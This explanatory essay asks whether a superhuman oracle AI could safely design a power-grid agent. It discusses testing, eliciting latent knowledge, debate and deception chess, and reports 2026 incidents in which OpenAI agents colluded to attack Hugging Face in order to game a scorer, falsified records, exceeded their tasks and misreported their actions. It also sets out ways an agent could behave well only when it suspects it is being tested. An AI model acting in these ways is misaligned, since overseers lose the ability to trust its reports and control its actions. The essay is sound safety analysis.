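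Suppose that each time a test exposes a flaw in the grid agent, the repair is equally likely to remove the cause or only the symptom. After five repairs, the agent passes every test. The chance that all five causes are gone is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and rerunning the same tests can't raise it.

OpenAI's recent models are a real example of a clean test result after repairs. After a security incident with its own agents in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in situations like the test. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings,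 and that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

OpenAI also distinguishes the tests it built after training from the others. The later tests are stronger evidence, because training can't have fitted the model to them. The grid company could go further and reserve some tests that it never uses to guide repairs, because passing a test means much less once the oracle has repaired the agent in response to it.

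### Getting better evidence from trials

Staged deployment means giving an agent more power step by step, with a check before each step. The grid agent could spend its first year only advising the human operators, then run one small district, and later a larger one. AI companies already do something like this. OpenAI required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests and go through a restricted period before most of its staff could use them as coding agents. It also planned to release Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

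The early stages use real trials instead of simulated ones, so they are good at exposing mistakes caused by a faulty simulator. If the agent gave sound advice on all 10,000 decisions in its first year, the upper limit on its failure rate in that role would be 0.03%, or three failures a year. But if severe ice storms come one year in ten, a one-year stage has a 90% chance of missing them, and the company would still have to simulate them.

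Starting with tasks that people can undo limits the harm from failures while the company tests the agent. The agent could choose repair dates, which engineers can change, before it gets control of the switches. The company would learn a lot about the agent's competence this way, but less about how it would act if a decision were permanent, because an agent with the wrong goal may have no reason to pursue it through repair dates.

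The oracle can't fit its design to tests it doesn't know about. The engineers could write the tests after the design is final and choose among them by rolling dice. A superhuman oracle could guess what many of the tests would cover, but not how the dice would land, so it would have to prepare the agent for everything the engineers might think of. This preparation would be useful even if the oracle's motives were bad.

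The company can also apply the random check that Armstrong and his co-authors suggested to the agent's real decisions. Each month it could pick 100 decisions at random and have experts investigate them thoroughly. The agent can't tell which decisions will be audited, because the company picks them afterwards. If 1,000 audited decisions all turn out to be sound, the failure rate over that period was probably below 0.3%. The experts must be able to judge the decisions in hindsight, and the audit comes too late to prevent harm, so it suits mistakes that are visible and reversible.

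How much a pass should reassure the company depends on how likely a bad agent would have been to pass too. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is an even chance that its agent has a certain fault, and that an agent without the fault always passes:

| Fault | Trial | Chance that a faulty agent passes | Chance that the agent is free of the fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 decision in 100 at random | 1,000 independent decisions | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
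| Fails only in severe ice storms | One ordinary year on the grid | 90% | 53% |
| Fails only in severe ice storms | Simulated storms that expose the fault 9 times in 10 | 10% | 91% |
| Behaves well whenever it might be in a test | Any test that it recognises | 100% | 50% |

Testing can therefore make the company very confident that its agent is competent in ordinary conditions, and fairly confident about emergencies that somebody thought to simulate. It provides little assurance about an agent that can recognise when it is being tested. Auditing real decisions doesn't fully solve this problem, because such an agent could treat the whole period in which it is audited and limited to small districts as one long test. It would have reason to behave well until it controlled so much of the grid that the company could no longer take it back.

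## Asking the oracle, or several oracles, whether the design is safe

The engineers are still unsure about their agent after testing it, but the oracle that designed it may already know how it will behave. The company could ask the oracle, "Will this agent do what we intend?" If the oracle knows the answer and gives it honestly, nobody at the company needs to understand ten million lines of code.

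Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows about matters its questioner can't observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of a diamond in a vault.

### A diamond and a camera

An AI runs the vault's security machinery, which is too complicated for the owner to operate. To choose its actions, the AI uses a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts the video that would follow. The AI then carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to human judges.

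The danger is a plan that tampers with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. People would approve of this plan, but the predictor could hardly have forecast the video correctly without also predicting the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors therefore want to add a reporter, a second part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

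People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. They then have to hope that it stays honest in hard cases. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
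- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

They agree whenever people can see what happened. After skilful tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

The screens in the grid company's control room are like the vault's camera. When the ice storm knocks out the meters and the agent cuts off power to the east, the screens show no blackout there. A translating oracle would warn the company in advance that 200 megawatt-hours of demand would go unmet. A simulating oracle would report that the east would have power, because that is what the engineers would conclude from their screens.

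It isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. The translator may be the more natural result, because the predictor already represents what is happening. But the training answers come from people, so in one sense training rewards imitating people. Christiano and colleagues also considered adding more cameras to watch each other. They thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because the owner would keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

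### What the 2026 theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues stated the problem formally and proved that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show which facts affect which others and what information each decision uses. For the grid, let Y be whether homes in the east have power, D the oracle's answer, E the evaluator's verdict on that answer and U the oracle's reward. If the evaluator can't observe Y, the reward depends on what the evaluator believes about Y rather than directly on Y.

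An answer is truthful if it matches Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the oracle considers most likely, so that

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other value y′, where the probabilities are the oracle's own. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train an honest oracle.

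The theorem makes these assumptions about the training:

1. The evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
2. That guess is correct under every training condition but wrong under at least one other condition.
3. The training method may produce any oracle that does as well as possible in training.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. An oracle that answers honestly gets full marks in training, because the evaluator always recognises the right answer.
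2. An "evaluation simulator", which always gives the answer the evaluator believes, gets full marks too. Under the training conditions, its answers are the same.
3. By the lemma about ambiguous goals, the method may therefore produce either one.
4. When the evaluator is wrong about something outside training, the evaluation simulator repeats the mistake. So the method can't guarantee an honest oracle.

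The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineers mark 1,000 answers about past blackouts, and the old logging rule leads them to the wrong conclusion about 20 of them. An honest oracle scores 980 and an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes are predictable, every oracle that gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineers mismarked 20 answers at random, the oracle couldn't predict which ones, and answering honestly could still be its best strategy.

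The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a method that produced an honest oracle 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. It also covers only training that depends on the oracle's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the oracle's internal calculations. Some of its assumptions make the company's task easier. It deals only with questions about the values of particular facts, and it assumes that the oracle and its developers divide the world into the same facts, whereas a superhuman oracle might have no concept that closely matches "what we intend".

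Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply equally to systems that aren't agents, and give Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI as an example. Even an oracle with no aims of its own could therefore fail in this way, if it had learned to predict the evaluator's opinion instead of the truth.

### Training on more than the answers

One way around the theorem is to reward an oracle for using what it knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy based on pairs of imagined worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same video. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds because it goes by what a person would see, while a direct translator's answer changes. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the hidden facts do.

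That would count against a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also vary its answers for the wrong reasons. In the grid example, it might answer "blackout" whenever the predictor's calculations included ice, and earn the reward without tracking whether anyone had power.

Developers can also train a model with a lie detector, but the detector's accuracy is critical. Cundy reports in the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that this training can produce an honest model, or backfire and produce one that gives deceptive answers 80% of the time.

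Training with a poor lie detector could teach a model which lies go undetected. If the detector catches 60 lies in 100, training discourages those 60 and may go on rewarding the other 40. The grid company would struggle to measure its detector's accuracy, because it would need a collection of the oracle's answers that it knew to be lies. It could use the detector only to check the finished oracle, and not in training. The oracle would then have had no practice at evading the detector, although a capable oracle might manage without practice.

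### Comparing several oracles

If the company has access to several oracles, it could isolate them, ask them all the same question and compare their answers. Oracles that can't communicate will agree only if each can guess what the others will say. The truth is an obvious guess because every oracle can work it out for itself, whereas oracles that lie would have to choose the same lie independently.

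How hard it is for lying oracles to match their answers depends on the question. If the company asks whether the agent is safe, two oracles that both want it built will both answer "yes" without any coordination. A better question is how many megawatt-hours of electricity the eastern district will go without in a particular storm. If each liar picked at random from 200 believable figures, two of them would match only once in 200 attempts on average. But this requires longer answers, which conflicts with the safeguard of limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

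But oracles can also agree on a false answer. Three evaluation simulators would all predict zero without having planned it, because that is the figure the engineers would read on their screens. Oracles that learned from the same text or the same graders may share other mistakes. Copies of one oracle could even agree on a deliberate lie, since each could predict the others by working out what it would say itself.

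Agreement between oracles is the strongest evidence when they come from different developers who used different data and methods. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, wherever the oracles come from. If one oracle predicts 200 megawatt-hours for a storm and another predicts zero, at least one of them is wrong, and the engineers know to study that storm.

### Debate before a human judge

The engineers may not be able to settle such a disagreement by themselves. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge and each tries to win.

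For the grid, one oracle could defend the design while another attacked it. The attacker might point out that if the radio mast serving the eastern district falls, the agent will cut power to the whole district. The engineers would probably never have found this flaw in ten million lines of code, but they could check the claim in an afternoon by simulating the fallen mast. Debate suits the search for flaws because the company needs only one confirmed flaw to reject the design.

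A debate between oracles works less well when it ends at a claim the engineers judging it can't check. Suppose the attacker predicts that the agent will make itself irreplaceable over six years, and the defender answers with a detailed forecast of the region's economy. The engineers would have to decide which oracle sounded more convincing. An attacker rewarded for winning also has an incentive to invent flaws in a good design. And if both oracles share a hidden goal of getting the agent built, the attacker can lose on purpose.

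The ability of the judge matters a great deal. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They used four games, including a debate and a search for deliberate flaws in computer code, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player who is weaker by g points has an expected score of

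1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)),

so someone 400 points weaker should score about 9%. Engels and colleagues estimated the supervisors' chances against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, even allowing for a chain of intermediate systems that supervised one another. The supervisors succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0% in finding the flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. Larger gaps reduced their chances further.

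Debate did much better than the others, which is a reason to prefer it. But these were AI systems playing particular games, and the figures depend on trends that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results. The gap between a human engineer and a superhuman oracle would also be far wider than 400 points.

### Advice in chess

Researchers can study this gap now in chess, because programs already play far better than any human. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player a superhuman adviser that is meant either to help the player win (friendly) or to make the player lose (hostile). The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is giving the advice. The odds are bad enough that always ignoring the adviser is better than always obeying it, so the player can benefit only by judging which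 advice to follow.

A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, or the player will stop listening. It has to find moves that look good to a human but turn out badly later. It may also give good advice for a while to earn trust, but if it gives too much, the player may win anyway. The friendly adviser has trouble too. The best move can look strange, so the adviser may have to recommend a weaker one that the player can understand. A hostile adviser can also imitate anything the friendly one says to prove its good intentions.

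Miller and colleagues wanted to train the advisers and the player together by machine learning and see when the player learned to ignore advice. Ignoring advisers with less than a 40% chance of being friendly would be worse news than ignoring only those below 20%. Sometimes even an adviser that is probably unfriendly is worth obeying blindly. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which, a player who guesses wins 10% of the time, while a player who follows an adviser with a 20% chance of being friendly wins at least 20% of the time.

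The grid company's position is different because it doesn't have to open a door. It already has a working grid, and a bad agent could leave it far worse off than no agent. A safety assurance from an oracle with a 20% chance of being friendly would be a poor reason to build the agent.

People later tried a version of the idea with human advisers. *Deception Chess* reports the first game, from November 2023. The player, Alex, had three advisers who were better at chess than he was. He didn't know which adviser was honest. The other two were trying to make him lose. His opponent was a chess program of moderate strength.

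Alex won, but afterwards he gave one of the liars a 70% probability of being the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice while waiting for a chance to betray him, and the program played so badly that the chance never came. The liar once invented a danger to Alex's queen to steer him away from what looked like the best move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved him from a serious mistake.

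Alex's method worked better than his judgment of people. He focused on whether each move was good, avoided positions that looked risky, and treated agreement between all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of one. The company could likewise reject any part of a design it didn't understand, though it would lose some good ideas.

The second game went worse. The player was new to chess, and the gap between him and his advisers was wider. They could rarely explain their suggestions more than a move or two ahead, so they argued from general principles, which the honest adviser struggled to use to his advantage. The player was running out of time when one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. The player captured it anyway, although he said afterwards that he had been sure the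 adviser who suggested it was a liar, and he was soon losing badly.

The organiser ran only two games. The second player had trouble with chess notation, so deception wasn't the only reason he lost. Two games can't establish how the danger grows with the gap in skill, but they fit the pattern that Engels and colleagues found.

In a related exercise, *AI debate*, readers questioned two pretend AIs about a chess position, and a human wrote the answers for both. One reader asked several careful questions, used one AI to check the other, and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one, whose move was a blunder. The deceptive AI had persuaded him that the reply refuting its move was harmless, so he never asked the honest AI about it. He concluded that he had been far too confident and would have needed at least two more questions, probably more.

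An adviser's confidence is another hazard. *AI Deception* (2023) describes experiments by Banovic and colleagues in which people followed a confident but untrustworthy chess AI even though a trustworthy one was also advising them. Consulting a second, honest oracle may therefore help little if the first sounds more confident.

### The agent inside the oracle's forecast

An honest oracle could still be wrong about the agent. The oracle might predict what the agent will do by running a detailed simulation of it at work. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in *Thinking inside the box* that if the simulated agent is intelligent enough, it may realise that someone is deciding whether to build it, and behave well in order to be built.

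This resembles an agent that recognises a test, except that the test now takes place inside the oracle. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that it is in a simulation. It would gain G by pursuing its own goal on the real grid, and lose L if it did so in a simulation and the company then decided not to build it. It does better by misbehaving only if

(1 − q)G > qL.

If q is 90%, G has to be more than nine times L. The agent might therefore behave perfectly throughout the simulation, and then on the real grid until something convinced it that the grid was real. The oracle could try to simulate that evidence too, but the agent might wait for something very hard to fake, such as ten years of detailed records from three million customers.

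The oracle could truthfully report that the agent behaved well in every simulation, even if the agent did so because it was unsure whether it was in one. The company should therefore also ask why the agent behaved well. A superhuman oracle might be able to answer by analysing the design directly instead of simulating it. If it found that the agent's good behaviour depended on this uncertainty, an honest answer would include that.

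### What an honest oracle would settle

If the company somehow knew that its oracle was honest and understood the agent completely, most of the earlier difficulties would become much smaller. The engineers could believe the oracle's answers when they asked whether the agent had a hidden goal, which days were missing from the simulator, or whether the proof depended on a false assumption.

The company would still have to word its questions carefully. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the oracle considers most likely. An oracle that puts the chance of disaster at 45% can therefore honestly answer that there will be no disaster. The company should ask for the probability instead.

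A truthful forecast may also answer the wrong question. Suppose the engineers ask whether any hospital on the grid will lose power in the next ten years, and the oracle truthfully answers "no". That answer may be true because the agent will raise prices so far that the smaller hospitals buy generators and leave the grid. The engineers would have wanted to know this, but their question covered only hospitals on the grid. An oracle that only answered questions truthfully would have no reason to mention it, though one that also tried to be helpful might.

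Specific questions can still be very useful. If the people watching the vault think to ask whether the video shows what is really happening, they don't need to understand how a thief faked it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to even very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI. The company could ask the same sort of question about every screen in its control room.

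The company could ask a broader question to cover dangers nobody has thought of: "If our engineers knew everything you know about this agent, what is the probability that they would still want to build it?" This covers the missing hospitals even if nobody mentions them. But the company has to specify how the engineers would learn what the oracle knows, because a year of lessons from a superhuman teacher could change what they want. If the oracle chose the lessons most likely to win their approval, it could truthfully report a high probability for an agent they would reject today.

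## Whether building the agent brings back the risk the restriction removed

Suppose the company has tested its agent, checked some proofs and questioned the oracle, and is now fairly confident about the agent's goals but not certain. If it goes ahead and builds the agent, does it lose the protection it had while the oracle only answered questions? The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Restricting an oracle to answers protects people because nothing happens until someone reads an answer and decides to act on it.
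2. The designed agent acts without anyone approving each step.
3. The company can't confirm that the agent has the goals the company intended.

If all three are true, building the agent lets a highly capable system with uncertain goals act in the world, which is the risk people restricted the oracle to avoid.

A system that advises differs very little from one that acts. *Tools versus agents* sets out Karnofsky's account, in which a tool describes the best action it has found, while an agent carries that action out. In notes posted online, Eli sketched an oracle for making plans and marked the final step as optional: the user carries out the plan or has the AI do it. The grid company approves the design only once, after which an agent that acts every second makes more than 31 million decisions a year.

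Even a restricted oracle can affect the world through its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes an oracle as an agent whose actions are text, with less control over the world than other agents and a narrower channel for affecting it. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a question-answering system can influence the world indirectly, which would be worrying if it had goals about the world. On this view, using an oracle to build an agent increases the influence the oracle already had.

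Human approval also protects people only if the approvers use their own judgment. If the company's operators already do whatever the oracle recommends, replacing them with an agent removes little protection. Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds.

A company that insists on human approval may also lose business to one that doesn't. *From AGI to ASI* predicts economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, and predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous. Steve's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* lists two common arguments against oracles, which are that there is a coordination problem and that nobody knows how to build a safe oracle.

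### What becomes of each safeguard

The company can keep every safeguard on the oracle itself, but the agent is outside nearly all of them.

The sealed enclosure still contains the oracle, but no enclosure can separate the agent from the grid, because the agent has to control switches and power stations to be useful. The company could still keep some of Armstrong's dumb barriers, such as a mechanical relay that disconnects an overloaded line whatever the software commands. It could also wire the agent so that it can send only commands from a fixed list.

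Having the oracle write the agent's code removes the limit on its output. At 30 characters a line and 8 bits a character, ten million lines of code contain 2.4 billion bits, about 1.5 billion times as much as an answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Compression would reduce that number, but a dishonest oracle could still easily hide something in the code. The company can avoid this only if its engineers write the candidate designs themselves and the oracle just picks one.

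A request for a design is also about as open-ended as a request can be, though the company can return to narrow questions afterwards.

The reset after each answer no longer helps against long plans, because a single design can contain a whole plan and the agent can remember it for years. But the company can now use the reset to check the design, by giving it back to the oracle without mentioning where it came from and asking what is wrong with it. The oracle may recognise its own style, but it won't remember why it wrote any particular part, unless it left itself a hint in the code.

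The agent is also riskier to switch off than the oracle. Without the oracle, the company loses only answers, but if it switches off the agent, something else has to start matching supply to demand within a second. Unless there is a backup and people who know how to run it, nobody will dare to switch the agent off.

### A dilemma about trustworthy oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general looked too hard. This suggests a dilemma for anyone who wants an oracle to design an agent. The company shouldn't build the agent if the oracle isn't safe enough to trust with the design, because the agent could be dangerous. But if the oracle is safe enough, its makers must have known how to give a superhuman system good motives, and they could probably have built a safe agent without the oracle.

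Armstrong argued that, for oracles in general, answering honestly requires much less than acting well. Whether this reply works for an oracle that designs an agent depends on what makes the oracle safe.

The reply fails if the oracle is safe only because of its box. In that case, its good record is no evidence of its motives, and the company has no more reason to trust the design than it would have without the box.

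An oracle that is safe because it is honest is much more useful. It has to know what the company wants, but it doesn't have to want the same thing. If the company asks whether a certain agent would do what the company intends, a true answer is just as valuable from an oracle that doesn't care about electricity. The oracle's makers could therefore have succeeded without being able to put the company's values into any machine, so it doesn't follow that they could have built the agent directly.

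However, a requirement can be short to state and still be hard to meet. Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to honesty, which is about as simple a goal as anyone could ask for. Eli's notes are instructive here because they end with a list of what his planning oracle would still need:

- a way to search through plans without producing a planner that has goals of its own;
- a way to stay suitably unsure about moral questions;
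- very good models of what people want;
- a way to stop the planner from exploiting gaps in those models.

Someone building an agent directly would face nearly the same four problems. If the makers of an oracle had solved all four, they would have little need for it.

But an oracle that only had to be honest would require less of its makers than Eli's. They could compare its answers with known facts on millions of questions, whereas nobody can check whether an agent will serve the company for ten years until ten years have passed. So a training method could work well for making an oracle honest and poorly for making an agent act as the company wants. The oracle would then help work out what its makers couldn't, such as what a company would want in an ice storm.

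A commenter on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* argues that even if solving the general problem is worth ten times as much as a narrower success, people may have underestimated its difficulty by more than a factor of ten. This is a reason to try for an honest oracle first, and the dilemma remains a partial objection only to oracles that would be as hard to build as the agent.

The reply also has a drawback, because anyone who uses an oracle to design an agent has to get two very capable systems right instead of one.

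### How the chances combine

The agent will serve the company if four conditions hold. The probabilities below are invented, and they are fairly optimistic.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The request captures what the company means | 0.95 |
| The oracle is really trying to provide it | 0.90 |
| No harmful trait passes to the agent unintentionally | 0.95 |
| Training teaches the intended goal | 0.90 |

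If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Each condition looks safe by itself, but together they leave the company with more than a one in four chance of a bad agent.

Now suppose that the company checks the design. Let g be the chance that a design is good before the check, and m the share of bad designs that the check misses. If every good design passes, the chance that a design which passes is good is

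g / (g + (1 − g)m).

A check that catches half the bad designs raises 0.73 to 0.84. One that catches nine in ten raises it to 0.96.

The assumption that failures are independent matters less than one might expect. The chances of failure are 5%, 10%, 5% and 10%. If no two failures ever happened together, the chance of a good agent would be 0.70, because the chances of failure would add up to 30%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be 0.90. With these inputs, the unchecked figure must therefore be between 0.70 and 0.90.

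The result depends much more on whether the check works equally well against every sort of bad design. Suppose the check catches nine in ten designs that are bad by accident. Suppose also that a dishonest oracle's designs are always bad, and that the check catches none of them because the oracle knows roughly what the engineers will look for. A design that passes then has a 0.86 chance of being good, instead of 0.96. About six in seven of the bad designs that pass come from a dishonest oracle, so catching more accidental faults would barely help.

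The check must also let good designs through. If it rejects half the good ones and half the bad ones, passing it is no evidence that a design is good, and the figure stays at 0.73.

A company whose check rejects a design will probably ask the same oracle for another. If the check is equally likely to catch every kind of bad design, a rejection raises the chance that the oracle is dishonest from 10% to 37%. Even if nothing else carries over from the first design, the second has only about a 51% chance of being good before it is checked. The engineers may feel reassured that their check caught a bad design, but they should trust the oracle less.

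The 0.9 chance that the oracle has good intentions is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has experience with a superhuman oracle. If that chance is only 0.5, the chance of a good agent is 0.41 before the check and 0.87 if the design passes a check that catches nine in ten bad designs of every sort.

The company also has to consider how much harm a bad agent could do. If the probability of a good agent is 0.96, the odds in its favour are about 27 to 1, so building it is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a bad agent would be less than 27 times the benefit from a good one. A good agent might make electricity somewhat cheaper, while a bad one could leave a region without power for a month.

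### What agents did beyond their instructions in 2026

Nobody has built an agent to a superhuman oracle's design, but agents that people have built sometimes go well beyond what their makers authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit known software faults. Each was supposed to work alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers.

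Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended errors in the test. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would be useful to the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, all on a small scale. Wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

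OpenAI didn't know at the time what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In September, OpenAI abandoned the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also become better at finishing long tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, described the difficulty of getting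 an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. This is a problem for the grid company, which wants an agent that keeps working through a storm.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and then took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

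OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

These cases support the third premise, since skilled developers with full access to their own models failed to foresee or notice what the models would do. They also show that an agent can understand a limit and still cross it. But they don't give the grid company a usable failure rate, because the Hugging Face agents were working on a hacking test with many impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

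The incidents are even weaker evidence about agents designed by an oracle, because people designed these agents. OpenAI's staff say the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from humans, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some who worked on the early stages of training said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but finds that humans were still central. A superhuman oracle might easily avoid the mistakes OpenAI made, or it might design agents whose misbehaviour was much harder to discover.

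AI companies may provide more relevant evidence if their models take over more of this work. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic's Jack Clark expects that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. He says people need tools to verify that AI systems do what humans intend.

### Weaker, narrower and reversible agents

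The argument so far assumes that the agent is about as dangerous as an unrestricted oracle would be. A company could try to make the agent less dangerous than that.

The company could ask for a grid agent that is just capable enough for the job, not superhuman at everything, and run it on a single server that the engineers bought themselves. Developers normally expect to be able to go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause it. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system whose alignment has failed might resist all three, but a modest agent probably couldn't.

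But a group of modest agents can do more than one such agent alone. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents on the message board reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Agents of the same design may also misbehave together. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. If the company put a copy of its agent in each of 400 substations, it would need to consider what the copies could do as a group, which a test of one copy wouldn't reveal.

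Giving the agent only one task helps less than limiting what it can access. Each agent in OpenAI's test had one narrow task. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a more ordinary case, in which someone asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the gym's software didn't enforce its own booking rules. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, it cancelled another person's reservation. The task was narrow, but the assistant had access to everyone's bookings. A grid agent that could only submit repair dates to a form would have far fewer opportunities to do something like this, but it also couldn't keep the grid balanced, which is much of why the company wanted an agent.

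Eli suggests preferring plans that people can reverse, and CSIRO's approach includes reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. But reversing a plan would not bring back patients who died in a blackout. The decision to use the agent may also become harder to reverse. After five years, the operators who knew how to run the grid may have retired, and the company may have sold the spare power stations that the agent made unnecessary. The company could avoid this by keeping the power stations and having people run the grid for one week every month, but that would be expensive and would look more wasteful the longer the agent performed well.

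The company could also use the oracle's advice to monitor the agent. Because the oracle would be more capable than the agent, the company would have an advantage over today's AI companies, which have to supervise their best models with weaker ones.

People certainly couldn't read everything themselves. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. The grid company would have less to read, but one agent that writes 1,000 tokens a second still produces 86 million a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the company would need more than 500 full-time readers.

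The oracle could read all of it and warn the engineers of trouble. But if an engineer has to consider each warning before stopping the agent, some responses will come too late. If a warning stops the agent automatically, the oracle is controlling part of the grid without anyone approving its decisions. The company would then have built an unrestricted agent and also removed the restriction from the oracle. An oracle that follows the agent's work in real time also needs a live connection to the grid's data, so its enclosure would no longer be sealed.

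A better compromise may be to have the agent announce its larger plans in advance. As CSIRO points out, nobody can anticipate every strange strategy, but anyone who reads "cancel somebody else's booking" can see what is wrong with it. An engineer would likewise see the problem with "cut off the eastern district". This works only if the agent describes its plans honestly and in a form people can read. If it presented the same plan as ten thousand switch settings, the engineer might not notice that they would cut off the district.

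The company needs complete coverage of whatever it monitors. METR estimated in October 2026 that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

### Conversion compared with building an agent directly

Conversion might be worse than having human engineers build a superhuman agent, because nobody at the company would understand the design. Human engineers don't fully understand the models they train either, but they know why they chose the data, what they tried and abandoned, and what they changed shortly before a fault appeared.

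This knowledge is valuable when something goes wrong. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators doing such work would need to run the models, read complete records of what the agents did, search the training data and interview staff. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour changed.

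An investigator at the grid company could ask only the oracle why the agent was designed as it was. If the oracle had handed over a finished model, the investigator might have no training data to search. A training recipe would be better for an investigation, since the company would have the data and could repeat the training with parts left out.

On the other hand, the company can question its oracle before it builds anything. It can ask for ten designs and take the plainest, have the oracle criticise each one, and ask which experiment is most likely to expose a fault. Human engineers often learn what their agent will do only by running it, and the first run of a superhuman agent is already dangerous.

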